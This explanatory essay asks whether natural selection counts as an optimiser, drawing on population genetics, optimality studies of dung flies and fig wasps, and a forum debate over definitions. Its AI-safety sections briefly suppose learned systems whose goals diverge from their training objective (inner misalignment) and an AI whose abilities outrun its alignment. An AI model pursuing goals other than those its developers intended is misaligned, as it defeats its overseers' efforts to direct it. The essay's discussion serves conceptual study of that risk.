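# Is biological evolution an optimiser, and how does it compare with a single superintelligence?

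## Natural selection and the meanings of "optimiser"

Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed natural selection in 1858 to explain how living things could come to look designed without a designer. The vertebrate eye is the standard example of such apparent design. Did anything in natural selection aim at the eye, and does the answer bear on what a superintelligence would do?

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, including planning. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent challenges to its control. The two ideas often appear together in writing on AI risk, but either can exist without the other. Several rival superintelligences would not be a singleton, and a strong enough world government would be one without any AI.

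Evolution is relevant to this debate because it produced human intelligence without anyone planning it. LessWrong's *Evolution*, a topic page on a forum that has hosted much of the debate, describes relative reproductive fitness as a single clear criterion that evolution selects, or "optimizes", for. Other writers think calling this optimisation is a mistake. Much of the disagreement comes from two different meanings of "optimiser", and both are hard to apply without knowing how selection works.

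### How selection works

Individuals in a population differ. Some of the differences pass from parents to offspring, and some of those affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Darwin illustrated this with wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more pups, and the pups tend to have long legs too. After many generations most of the wolves have long legs, without any wolf having to try for them.

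Darwin compared natural selection to breeders choosing which dogs or pigeons will mate. In the wild, hunger, predators, disease and harsh weather take the breeder's place. These checks stop populations from growing without limit, and they harm some variants more than others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes how a long series of small improvements turns a patch of light-sensitive tissue into an eye. Selection at each step depends only on which animals reproduced at that step. A patch that distinguishes light from shadow spreads because animals with it leave more descendants, and it would spread just the same if lenses were physically impossible.

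In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to variation, differential fitness and heredity, and many later authors have followed him. His list has gaps as a strict definition, one of which the philosopher Samir Okasha found. Long-legged wolves may have more pups, and pups may resemble their parents on average, yet the next generation need not have longer legs if the long-legged wolves with many pups pass on their leg length poorly and those with few pass it on well. Darwin also applied his theory to populations that do not change, such as plants that keep two forms of flower, which he thought promoted crossing.

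Philosophers use "natural selection" both narrowly, for the sorting of variants by reproductive success, and widely, for the whole cycle, including inheritance. The wide use suits the dispute about optimisation better, because an eye takes many rounds of sorting and inheritance to evolve. In what follows, natural selection means the change in a population that results when heritable variants leave different numbers of descendants.

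### Fitness

Fitness is the expected number of descendants of a variant in a given environment, usually measured relative to its rivals. Strength and health affect fitness only when they affect reproduction. Because fitness is an expected number, chance deaths do not change it, so the fitness of long legs stays the same if lightning happens to kill a long-legged wolf.

Biologists use the number in two forms, which *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* keeps apart. Absolute fitness predicts how a variant's own numbers will change, which is what one needs to know about extinction. Relative fitness predicts how its share will change against a competitor. For asexual organisms, *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* gives the standard rule:

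share in the next generation = present share × (relative fitness of the variant ÷ average relative fitness of the population)

A variant can have a relative fitness above 1 while its absolute fitness is below 1. If the ordinary type leaves 0.900 offspring per individual and a variant leaves 0.909, the variant has a relative fitness of 1.01. Its share grows every generation, but the whole population shrinks by about a tenth each time and is heading for extinction. Whether selection tends to raise a population's average fitness is a separate question, and the answer is less simple than one might expect.

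### A variant with a one per cent advantage

The simplest case is a haploid population, one whose members carry a single copy of each gene, as bacteria do. Let a variant have an advantage *s* of 0.01, so that it leaves 101 descendants for every 100 that the ordinary type leaves. Write *q* for the frequency of the variant and *p* for that of the ordinary type. ICTS's *Selection Notes 2*, course notes on population genetics, give the frequencies one generation later:

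q′ = q(1 + s) / (1 + sq)

p′ = p / (1 + sq)

Dividing one equation by the other removes the awkward denominator:

q′/p′ = (q/p)(1 + s)

The ratio *q*/*p* is the odds of the variant. These odds grow by a factor of 1 + s every generation, and so by a factor of (1 + s)^t over *t* generations.

A variant at a frequency of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, and at 99% its odds are 99 to 1, so the odds have to grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. If they grow by 1% per generation, this takes ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.01, or about 924 generations. The variant takes 241 generations to rise from 1% to 10%, 442 to go from 10% to 90%, and another 241 to reach 99%. The whole replacement takes 38 or 39 days for a bacterium that divides every hour, and about 23,000 years for a species with a generation of 25 years.

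The starting frequency has little effect on how long a variant takes to spread, because the time depends on the logarithm of that frequency. A variant that starts at one in a million needs about 1,850 generations to reach 99%, which is only twice as long as a variant that starts at 1%, a frequency ten thousand times higher.

All of this assumes an infinite population, in which a variant with an advantage increases every generation. A real mutation begins as one copy in one individual, and for that copy the formula is badly misleading, because an individual has a whole number of offspring, which may be zero. If family sizes follow a Poisson distribution (the pattern that results from many independent, individually unlikely chances), an individual with an average of 1.01 offspring has none 36% of the time. For a mutation with no advantage the figure is 37%, so the advantage hardly affects whether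 a mutation survives its first generation.

R. A. Fisher opened this line of analysis in 1922, and J. B. S. Haldane finished the calculation in 1927. Call the chance that the new variant eventually dies out *E*. The line ends if the first carrier has no offspring, or has one whose line ends, or has two whose lines both end, and so on:

E = P₀ + P₁E + P₂E² + P₃E³ + …

Here P₀ is the probability of no offspring, P₁ the probability of one, and so on. With Poisson family sizes, the sum simplifies to E = exp(−(1 − E)(1 + s)), and when *s* is small, the chance of survival, 1 − E, is about 2*s*. A single new copy with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 2% chance of establishing itself and is otherwise lost by chance.

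Even a mutation with a 10% advantage disappears about 80% of the time. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, remarks that this often surprises students. Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, states the 2*s* rule for roughly Poisson family sizes and a sufficiently small advantage. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general form for large populations of constant size: 2*s* divided by the variance in the number of offspring (about 1 in the Poisson case). If a few individuals produce most of the young and the variance is 5, the chance of survival for a mutation with a 1% advantage drops from 2% to 0.4%. In the shrinking population described above, the better variant leaves only 0.909 offspring per head, so a new copy is certain to die out however well it does against its rivals.

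On average, about fifty mutations with a 1% advantage have to arise before one takes hold. Luck largely determines which one does, so populations under the same selection pressure can adapt through different genes. Charlesworth gives human resistance to malaria as an example.

### Genetic drift

Genetic drift is change in the frequency of variants through chance alone. It can eliminate new mutations early, but it also affects common variants. In Fisher's model, one generation of random sampling adds a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the number of gene copies in the population, where *p* is the variant's frequency. Chance can therefore outweigh a small advantage more easily in a small population. If a variant is at 50% in a population with 100 copies, chance typically moves it about 5 percentage points up or down in a generation, while a 1% advantage moves it up by a quarter of a point.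 With a million copies, chance typically moves it by only a twentieth of a point, so the effect of the advantage is five times as large.

Biologists disagreed from the start about how much drift matters. Two Dutch biologists, Arend and Anna Hagedoorn, had argued that random survival reduces the variability of a species more than selection does. Fisher wrote a hostile review of their book and calculated that the effect would be extremely slow in populations of realistic size. Sewall Wright, who introduced the name "drift", later found that Fisher's rate was half the correct value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*, there is now also disagreement about what drift is, although there seems to be agreement that it is a chance element in evolution. Drift matters for the question of optimisation because it means that selection pushes a population only on average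 and over time, and does not guarantee any particular improvement.

### The strict definition of "optimiser"

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) wanted to know when a trained neural network has acquired a goal of its own, so *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimiser by its internal workings. An optimiser in this sense is a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective, which must be explicitly represented within the system.

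Hubinger and colleagues give a bottle cap as an example of something that is not an optimiser. The cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it runs no search; its designer did that. The example illustrates their distinction between what a thing is optimised for (its purpose) and what it optimises for (its goal, if it has one). Behaviour alone cannot show whether something has a goal, because one can always invent an objective that fits, such as "behave like a bottle cap".

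Yet the same paper calls evolution a "base optimizer", which its glossary defines as an optimiser that searches among algorithms according to some objective. It says that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on copies of one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry. On this account, human brains are also optimisers, produced by evolution's search, and their objectives need not match evolution's. AI researchers call such a mismatch inner misalignment.

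It is not obvious how evolution passes Hubinger and colleagues' own test. A training program contains a formula for the error it is meant to reduce, but it is hard to say where a forest would contain a corresponding formula for fitness. In a footnote, they add that the real situation is more complicated and that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that such a thing can exist. Their use of the word "optimiser" for evolution is therefore weak evidence that it is one in the strict sense.

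### The broad definition

Under a broader definition, also used in discussions of AI risk, an optimisation process is any process that reliably moves a system towards a small set of states that rank high on some measure, regardless of how the process works internally or whether anything represents that measure.

We can test "reliably" by starting the system from many different conditions, or disturbing it along the way, and checking whether it still ends up in the same small set of states. Builders working on a house pass this test. If a vandal knocks down a wall, the builders put it up again, and the finished house still matches the plan. Billiard balls in motion fail, because nudging one ball changes the final arrangement of the whole table. The bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it also fails because spilled water does not flow back in.

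This definition does not require us to identify which part of a system does the optimising. A tree that loses a branch grows new ones and continues towards its full size, but it makes no sense to divide the tree into an optimiser and the material being optimised. The definition therefore suits evolution, which also has no central part directing it.

### Four systems under the two definitions

Gradient descent, which appears in the table below, is the usual way to train a neural network. It makes many small changes to the network's parameters, each of which reduces a measured error.

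| System | Optimiser in the strict sense? | Optimisation process in the broad sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a heater | No: it stores a target temperature but follows a fixed rule, without search | Yes: the room returns to the target after someone opens a window |
| Ball rolling down into a valley | No: it has neither a search nor an objective | Yes, weakly: it reaches the bottom from any point on the slopes, but a fence stops it |
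| Gradient descent | Yes: it searches parameter settings by their measured error | Yes: it recovers from many disturbances to the parameters |
| Chess program that plans ahead | Yes: it searches possible moves and scores the results | Yes: it reaches won positions against many different replies |

Gradient descent can recover from some disturbances but not others. For example, it can find the square root of 2 by minimising the error (x² − 2)², starting at x = 1 and subtracting a tenth of the error's slope at each step. The next three values are 1.4, 1.422 and 1.409, and the values settle at 1.414. If someone overwrites the value with 0.5 in the middle of the run, the next three are 0.85, 1.28 and 1.46, and the values again settle at 1.414. If someone overwrites it with 10 instead, the next value is −382, and the values then grow in magnitude without limit.

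Gradient descent also exposes a weakness in the strict definition. Some update rules reach the best value without ever calculating the objective. Repeatedly replacing y by y(1.5 − xy²/2) brings y to 1/√x from any reasonable starting value, yet the rule contains no measure of error. A mathematician can work out from the rule what it minimises, but it is unclear whether the rule itself "explicitly represents" that objective. Hubinger and colleagues concede that optimisation has no formal specification yet, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent pursuit of an objective.

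The chess program shows how the two definitions serve different purposes. Suppose an engineer stores the program's move for every position in an enormous table. A machine that only looks up moves in this table plays exactly the same games. It is still an optimiser in the broad sense, but not in the strict sense, because it does not search. The broad sense can be enough for someone playing against the machine. The strict sense is more useful for predicting what a system will do in a situation its makers never covered, because a search, unlike a table, can produce a new answer there.

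The rolling ball is a problem for the broad definition. *Defining optimization*, an online reference page, notes that most attempted definitions include any system with an attractor, a set of states into which the system settles, such as a hot iron bar whose temperature evens out. According to the page, people care about optimisation because it is unusual, surprising or impressive, and the iron bar is none of these. Another problem is that one can choose the measure after the event and declare that whatever happened was the target.

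The natural fix is to treat the broad sense as a matter of degree. A robot designed to get the ball to the bottom of the valley will lift it over a fence, so the ball and robot together can reach the bottom despite disturbances that would stop the ball alone. The claim that evolution is an optimisation process in the broad sense therefore becomes interesting only once its defenders specify the measure, say how small the set of favoured states is, and show how much disturbance the process can absorb.

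### Three senses of "directed"

"Directed" causes similar trouble, because it can mean pushed consistently one way, guided by a represented goal, or guided by foresight.

The variant with the 1% advantage is an example of the consistent push. In a large population, its frequency rises every generation for 924 generations. Biologists call this kind of spread directional selection. A thermostat has a represented goal, the temperature on its dial, but no foresight, since it turns the heating on only after the room has cooled. A chess program that works through the likely replies before it moves has both a represented goal and foresight.

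Darwin's example of pigeon breeders helps to distinguish the meanings of "optimiser". A breeder who wants a fuller tail pictures that tail and can predict which pairing is likely to produce it. Over the years, the breeder's choices push the flock steadily in one direction. Hawks and hard winters could push a wild flock towards the same tail without anything representing a tail or making predictions.

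There is therefore more than one answer to the question of whether anything aimed at the eye. Selection may well have pushed towards sharper sight for very long periods, but without foresight. Mutations do not arise because they will be useful later, and natural selection sorts variants by the descendants they actually leave. People still disagree about whether fitness counts as a goal when no part of nature represents it.

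## The case that evolution is an optimisation process

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, holds that evolution optimises even though nothing in it represents a goal. The best-known statement of this view is his 2007 essay *An Alien God*. He begins with the theologian William Paley, who argued that anyone who finds a watch can infer a watchmaker. Yudkowsky agrees with Paley that organisms are too well arranged to have come together by luck, so some process must have arranged them. But he thinks Paley was wrong to assume that the process had to be a mind.

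Yudkowsky argues that believers in a Creator were nearer the truth than people who thought mice arose spontaneously from straw and dirty shirts, because evolution is "closer to God than it is to pure random entropy". Mutations arise by chance, but chance alone does not determine which of them spread. Genes differ in their effects on the body, and those differences correlate with how many copies of each gene reach the next generation. The correlation may be slight, but it holds in every generation for millions of years.

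### What the process favours

The broad definition of optimisation means little if people can pick the measure afterwards. Yudkowsky answers that evolution's measure rules out some traits. A gene for a better rattle can spread among rattlesnakes only if the rattle leads to more copies of that gene, perhaps because large animals hear it and do not step on the snake. The gene would not spread if the rattle helped only hikers, although the biologist George Williams joked that many non-biologists think rattlesnakes grow rattles for people's benefit.

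The same measure allows for some kinds of sacrifice. Suppose a gene makes an animal give up one unit of food so that its brother gains three. A full brother has an even chance of having inherited the same copy, so for every unit that the gene's carriers lose, other carriers gain one and a half on average. The gene can therefore spread even though it harms the animal that gives up the food.

The measure also applies within one population at a time. Yudkowsky says that there are as many "evolutions" as there are reproducing populations. Genes that make foxes better at catching rabbits become more common among foxes, and genes that make rabbits better at escaping become more common among rabbits. Foxes and rabbits would be as absurd in a single design as a toaster with one part that brings current to the coils and another that keeps it away, but they make sense as the products of two opposing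 processes. The claim that evolution optimises therefore applies separately to foxes and to rabbits, and does not imply that anything optimises the ecosystem they share.

Being an optimiser does not make evolution kind. Ichneumon wasps paralyse caterpillars, and their larvae then eat the caterpillars alive. Anaesthetising the prey would barely reduce the number of descendants a wasp leaves, but it would not increase it either, so selection does not favour a gene for it. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out, and selection does not favour a painless death because it would not affect how many offspring they leave. A designer who cared even slightly about animals would have made both changes. Yudkowsky takes their absence as a sign that evolution has no mind to persuade.

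### The improbability of an eye

The argument from improbability is easier to judge with numbers. *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (1994), by the Lund University biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger, provides some. Nilsson and Pelger start with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. They change a length, a width or the density of a protein by 1% at a time, and they require each change to improve the image that the laws of optics allow.

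The patch first sinks into a cup, so that light from different directions falls on different cells. The rim then closes in, which sharpens the image as in a pinhole camera. Finally, protein becomes denser in the middle of the clear material inside the cup, forming a lens. After 1,829 steps of 1%, the patch has become a focused eye like that of a fish.

If chance alone decided, at each step, whether the part in question grew or shrank by 1%, the probability that all 1,829 changes would go the right way would be 1 in 2^1829, or about 1 in 10^550. This understates the probability of producing an eye by chance, since many other arrangements of tissue would also be able to see. But even if 10^100 different routes led to equally good eyes, the probability would be only about 1 in 10^450.

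Suppose instead that a change stays if it improves the image and disappears if it does not. Each step then takes two attempts on average, and the whole eye takes about 3,700 rather than 10^550. The core of the argument is that a process that keeps small improvements could have produced eyes, whereas luck could not plausibly have done so.

The argument also requires each intermediate stage to be better than the one before it. If the animal's sight got worse at any point along the route, this kind of selection would stop there. Nilsson and Pelger's main contribution was to describe a route along which sight never gets worse.

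They also estimated how long the journey would take. Breeders have a standard formula for how far the average of a trait moves in one generation:

change = heritability × intensity of selection × spread of the trait

Nilsson and Pelger assumed that half of the variation in the trait is heritable, that the trait varies by about 1% around its average, and that the animals that breed differ from the average by only a hundredth of that spread. Multiplying these gives a change of 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 0.005% per generation, so each 1% step takes about 200 generations. The whole sequence takes about 364,000 generations. For a small animal that breeds once a year, that is less than 400,000 years, compared with the more than 500 million years that animals have had eyes.

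*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that Nilsson and Pelger's work on the eye is a theoretical model, though people often call it a simulation. They did not simulate a population of animals evolving eyes. The model assumes that selection always favours a sharper image and that suitable variation is always available. It starts with working light-sensitive cells and leaves out the nerves and brain an animal needs to use an image. The result is good evidence that small improvements can turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye and that there was enough time for this to happen, but it doesn't show how any real lineage evolved eyes.

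Real lineages provide some support for the view that evolution is an optimisation process. Octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, from ancestors that probably had little more than light-sensitive spots. The broad definition of an optimisation process requires that different routes lead to similar results, as they did here.

### Optimality models

Biologists who study behaviour have made this view more exact with optimality models, which John Maynard Smith and others developed from the 1970s. These models predict what animals do by assuming that selection has maximised something. The modeller lists the options open to the animal, chooses a quantity that should track fitness, such as food gained per minute, and writes down the constraints. The modeller then predicts that the animal will take the option that yields the most of that quantity within those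 constraints.

Optimality models usually leave out genes. *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994) explains that modellers expect natural selection to overcome any genetic or developmental constraint on a trait that matters enough. This is a substantial assumption, and one of its first quantitative tests used the yellow dung fly.

Male dung flies gather around fresh cowpats, seize females as they arrive, copulate with them, and guard them while they lay eggs. Most females already carry sperm from earlier matings. A male who copulates for longer displaces more of that sperm, but with diminishing returns, and every extra minute delays his search for another female. How long he should continue depends on the trade-off between the two.

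Geoff Parker, who began studying the flies in the 1960s, needed to know how many eggs a male gains from each extra minute. Genetic markers were not available, so he irradiated some males with cobalt-60, as he recalls in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*. Their sperm could still fertilise eggs, but the eggs did not hatch, which let him work out what share each male had fertilised. On average, the last male to mate fertilised over 80% of the eggs the female had yet to lay.

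The calculation that follows from this is short. Let *t* be the length of copulation, *T* the time a male needs to find and guard a female, and *c* the rate at which he replaces the sperm she has stored. His share of the eggs is 1 − e^(−ct), and his rate of success is

(1 − e^(−ct)) / (T + t)

The rate is highest when one more minute of copulation adds as much as the average minute of the whole cycle. Ecologists call this the marginal value theorem and also use it to predict when an animal should leave a partly stripped berry bush. Here it gives the condition e^(ct) = 1 + c(T + t).

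Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, put *c* × *t* at about 2.2 for real flies, where *c* is the fertilisation rate constant and *t* is copulation time. This corresponds to fertilising 89% of the eggs. Copulation lasts about 36 minutes, so *c* is about 0.061 per minute. Parker's field estimate of *T*, the time a male spends finding and guarding a female, was about 156 minutes. With these values, the optimal copulation time is about 42 minutes, compared with the observed 36.

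This agrees with the published prediction. *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) reports a prediction of 42 minutes and an observed average of around 36, so the model's prediction is about a sixth longer than the observed average.

The discrepancy looks smaller when measured in eggs. By the formula above, a male who stops at 36 minutes gains eggs at 99.3% of the best possible rate, compared with 59% for one who stops at 10 minutes and 84% for one who continues for 100 minutes. The rate changes little near the optimum. The remaining gap is probably due to something the model leaves out, rather than to weak selection. Even a variant with a 1% advantage, once established, can take over a large population within a few thousand generations, so if the lost 0.7% carried over into fitness, selection should eventually remove it.

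One possible explanation was the behaviour of other males, since the value of a strategy can depend on what rivals do. Parker allowed for this in his earliest model by looking for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can beat once everyone has adopted it. Adding the same idea to the later model barely changes the result.

Body size was a harder test of the model. As expected, small males copulate for longer, because they transfer sperm more slowly and take longer to secure a female. Simmons and colleagues describe how an early model predicted the times well except for very small males, who stopped much sooner than predicted. In that model, sperm went straight into the female's storage organs. Studies of tissue and of labelled sperm then showed that sperm first enter another chamber, the bursa, and that the female's movements carry them from there to the storage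 organs. A new model that included this anatomy predicted times close to those observed for males of every natural size.

The anatomical work provided separate evidence for this constraint, so the model is less open to the criticism that a modeller can always rescue an optimum by inventing another constraint. The model fits less well for virgin females. It predicts that males should spend only about 11 minutes with a virgin, because she has no stored sperm to displace, but they spend as long with virgins as with other females. Perhaps they cannot tell the difference. Virgins make up only about 3% of the females at the dung, so the mistake has little effect on males' average reproductive success.

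Biologists who use such models generally assume an optimum to test whether they have understood the constraints, and do not treat a good fit as proof that the animal is optimal. A single success is therefore only indirect evidence that selection optimises. Still, a male could copulate for two minutes or two hours, and it would be odd for the prediction to come within six minutes of the observed time if selection did not push males towards fertilising more eggs.

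### Sex ratios in fig wasps

Biologists can test several predictions at once on fig wasps. Females enter a fig, lay their eggs and die there. Their sons mate inside the fig, and their daughters fly away. If only one mother lays in a fig, her sons compete only with one another, so she does best with just enough sons to mate with all her daughters. The more mothers there are, the more her sons can gain at the expense of other mothers' sons.

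W. D. Hamilton, a British evolutionary biologist, worked out the stable result. In its simplest form, with *n* mothers in every fig, the share of sons should be (n − 1)/2n. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical observed values to set against it:

| Mothers in the fig | Predicted share of sons | Typical observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just enough to mate with the daughters | About 10% |
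| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 40% |
| Many | Approaches 50% | Levels off around 50% |

Fig wasps suit the test well because researchers can count the mothers' corpses in each fig and easily tell sons from daughters (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2021, *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*).

The close fit in the table overstates the theory's accuracy. Fig wasps are often inbred, and because of the way they inherit their genes, inbreeding lowers the predicted share of sons, so exact predictions must account for inbreeding as well as the number of mothers. Frank (1985), in *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II. On applying the theory*, found strong support for the direction of the effect, but the wasps had consistently fewer sons than earlier models predicted. Greeff and Kjellberg likewise conclude that mothers who share a fig typically lay too many daughters.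 They add that a bias towards daughters raises fitness greatly, whereas adjusting that bias to the number of mothers adds comparatively little. Like the dung flies, the wasps have achieved the large gain but are less exact about the small one.

Fig wasp mothers may adjust their sex ratios without counting their rivals. In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015) let mothers from five species lay for one hour and then killed them with ether. Between 66% and 70% of the offspring were male, compared with 14% to 21% when mothers laid for their whole lives. Mothers lay most of their sons first, and mothers in a crowded fig lay fewer eggs, so crowding automatically raises the share of sons. Laying sons first is a simple rule that gives roughly the right sex ratio in most figs, and it could also explain why the ratio is only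 roughly right.

### Uphill from where the population stands

All of these examples fit a modest version of the claim, that evolution optimises locally. Biologists often picture this with a fitness landscape, in which each genotype's height is its fitness. Mutation produces variants close to those already in the population. The fitter ones tend to spread, and the next mutations start from there. The population thus tends to move uphill, although most improvements are lost by chance.

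This works best when the landscape changes slowly. At the rate in Nilsson and Pelger's model, a trait moves by 1% in 200 generations. A population can therefore keep up if the best size for a lens shifts by 1% every thousand generations, but it falls further and further behind if the best size shifts by 1% every fifty.

A population can also get stuck on a low hill, unable to reach a better design because not every step towards it would be an improvement. In the human retina, the nerves lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and have to pass back through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. Octopuses and some other animals have the nerves behind the cells. An engineer could turn the cells round and reroute the nerves in a single revision, but no single mutation does both, and Yudkowsky notes that an animal with only half of the change would be blind.

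Those who call evolution an optimisation process in this sense do not claim that it has foresight, or a goal represented anywhere in nature. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the human sense of taste. An engineer would have made food taste good when it supplied what the body lacked, so lettuce would be delicious to someone who was overweight. Calories were reliably scarce for our ancestors, so genes for liking them spread, and the process could not anticipate a time when cheeseburgers would be cheap.

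## The case that evolution is not an optimiser

One can accept that selection shaped the eye and still deny that evolution is an optimiser. Stephen Fowler, who writes about AI alignment on the LessWrong forum, takes this position in his draft *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes referred to as “optimisers”*. Hubinger and colleagues count evolution as an optimiser, but Fowler gives three reasons why it does not meet their own strict definition, which requires an internal search and a represented objective.

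### No separate system does the optimising

An engineer who designs a bottle cap is separate from the cap being optimised. Fowler finds no such separation in evolution, which is a change in a population's genes over generations, because no separate thing called "evolution" causes the change. If someone replies that the system optimises itself, Fowler asks what the system is, since it could be the environment, all carbon-based life, or all the matter on the Earth's surface.

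He calls this his weak argument, and I agree that it is weak, because a tennis player who practises her serve is both improving something and being improved. A commenter replied to Fowler that some optimisation processes have a part that runs them and others don't, and asked whether anyone's reasoning about AI had ever depended on the difference.

### Nothing represents the objective

Fowler's next argument, which he thinks is much stronger, is that nature has no single representation of what selection favours, whereas a program that trains a neural network does. The length of a wolf's legs, the speed of the deer and the harshness of the winter all affect how many pups the wolf leaves, but nothing combines them into a score.

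The same commenter asked Fowler to imagine two machines that train a language model. One runs a program that contains a formula for the model's error at predicting text. The other makes the same changes to the model but never calculates the error. The commenter asked why anyone would care which machine represents the objective, since both end up with the same model for the same reason.

Fowler guessed that the second machine would be wildly inefficient, like an enormous table of answers worked out in advance. The commenter then pointed to the one-line rule for approximating 1/√x, which replaces *y* by *y*(1.5 − *xy*²/2). If *x* is 4, the right answer is 0.5. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives:

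| Repetitions | Value of *y* | Gap between 4 and 1/*y*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 7.11 |
| 1 | 0.396 | 2.38 |
| 2 | 0.470 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.497 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.49998 | 0.0003 |

The gap shrinks every time, although the rule never calculates it, and four repetitions are hardly inefficient.

The commenter suspected that Hubinger and colleagues required an optimiser to represent its objective to stop people from inventing objectives that even a rock would satisfy. Rocks would also fail a looser requirement, that someone who inspects how the process works should be able to deduce its objective fairly easily, without running the whole process to see what comes out.

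Evolution partly meets the looser requirement. If variants are heritable and differ in their expected number of descendants, we can deduce that those with more will tend to spread. But we can't deduce from this alone that wolves will evolve longer legs, because that also depends on their prey and the ground they run on. Similarly, the objective in chess is checkmate, but knowing this helps very little in working out which opening move is best.

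### A target that moves with the population

Fowler's remaining argument uses an idea from physics. A map of a mountain range could be covered in arrows that point downhill. The arrows always lead from higher places to lower ones, so a ball that rolls with plenty of friction eventually stops in a hollow. Physicists call a field of arrows conservative if some quantity like height accounts for all of them.

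The theme park near Fowler has a ride called the Lazy River, a level, artificial channel that forms a loop, with underwater fans pushing the water round it. You can draw arrows for the current too, but no set of heights could account for them. Suppose the loop is 200 metres long and we try to explain the current as a slope that drops one centimetre in every metre. After one lap, a floating ball should be two metres lower than where it started, but it is back in the same place.

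Fowler concludes that evolution has no fixed objective, because what selection favours depends on the population itself as well as on its surroundings. He points out that some populations return to earlier states, such as side-blotched lizards, in which the mix of throat colours shifts in a repeating cycle. Selection could not produce such a cycle if it always pushed a population up a fixed fitness landscape, because every step would take the population higher.

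Brette, in *Theory of evolution*, applies similar reasoning to the beginning of reproduction. He imagines a world of organisms that do not reproduce, until one starts to do so by accident. Its descendants fill the Earth until resources run short and organisms begin to die, all with the same probability. Suppose there are then a million organisms, including a thousand of the old kind, and that in each round a tenth of all organisms die and newborns of the reproducing kind replace them. After 66 rounds, fewer than one of the old kind remains on average. Being unable to reproduce did no harm until reproduction changed the environment. Brette concludes that the criterion of optimisation does not exist before the process itself, unless one accepts a very broad one.

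We can avoid this problem by defining fitness as the expected number of descendants. By that definition, the organism that multiplied was fitter from its first division, well before the others were in any danger. The measure stays the same as the world fills up, although the consequences of being fitter change.

The commenter made much the same point to Fowler using AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's opponent improved whenever AlphaZero did, so the best way to play kept changing during training. If we can say that AlphaZero's objective was always checkmate, we can equally say that evolution's objective is always genetic fitness, even though the behaviour that achieves it keeps changing. AlphaZero's training did lead to very strong play instead of cycling through the same strategies, but nothing in the set-up guaranteed this.

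The example of AlphaZero persuaded Fowler more than anything else in the thread. He wrote that it made him "lose substantial confidence" in his original argument, because any reasonable definition of optimisation should include AlphaZero's training, and similar training on a different game could get stuck in a loop. He gave up the idea that evolution is fundamentally different from everything else people call an optimiser.

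Fowler did keep one distinction between AlphaZero and evolution. An engineer can find the conditions for checkmate in AlphaZero's training program, and with a few edits the program could learn to lose as fast as possible. Nobody can edit fitness in this way, so a person who wants a population to evolve differently has to change its surroundings and wait. Fowler was still fairly confident that the definition's requirement of an explicit internal representation needs changing, so he doubted the definition more than he doubted that evolution is an optimiser.

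Other commenters found machine-learning systems that cycle through the same states. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one neural network (the generator) produces images and another (the discriminator) is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator may settle on a single image that fools the discriminator. The discriminator then memorises that image, the generator switches to another, and eventually they return to the first.

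Two numbers are enough to produce the same behaviour. One program adjusts *x* to make the product *xy* smaller, while another adjusts *y* to make it larger, starting from *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. The second program raises *y*, because *x* is positive. Once *y* is positive, the first program lowers *x* until it falls below zero, and then the second starts to lower *y*. If the steps are very small, the pair keeps circling the point where both are zero. On a graph, the arrows for these steps form a Lazy River, although each program follows an objective that someone wrote down.

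A cycle proves that the two programs together are not progressing towards anything, although something in the system may still be optimising. Fowler's argument counts equally against the claim that selection always improves a population as a whole.

One commenter defended the narrower claim that evolution optimises locally, and gave horseshoe crabs and coelacanths as examples of animals that have reached a stable optimum. These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because a shortage of useful mutations would also keep an animal's form the same. The dung flies and fig wasps support the claim better, because biologists compared them with a calculated optimum.

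### Whether the differences matter

The commenter who brought up AlphaZero also objected more broadly that any two things people compare will differ, and that a difference matters only if the argument using the comparison depends on it. For example, evolution began billions of years before machine learning, but that doesn't weaken an argument about AI.

Fowler accepted this. His draft had criticised the use of evolution in the "Sharp Left Turn", Nate Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities may suddenly generalise much further than its good behaviour does, but he now agreed that the features he had listed could not refute Soares. He still thought Soares could have made the point without mentioning evolution, and so avoided a long dispute over the comparison.

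The test is easier to apply to a complete argument, such as this one, which AI researchers often repeat: evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, yet humans use contraception, so an AI that people optimise for human values may not pursue those values either. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* sets out this argument and objects that its first step is a shorthand and "technically incorrect".

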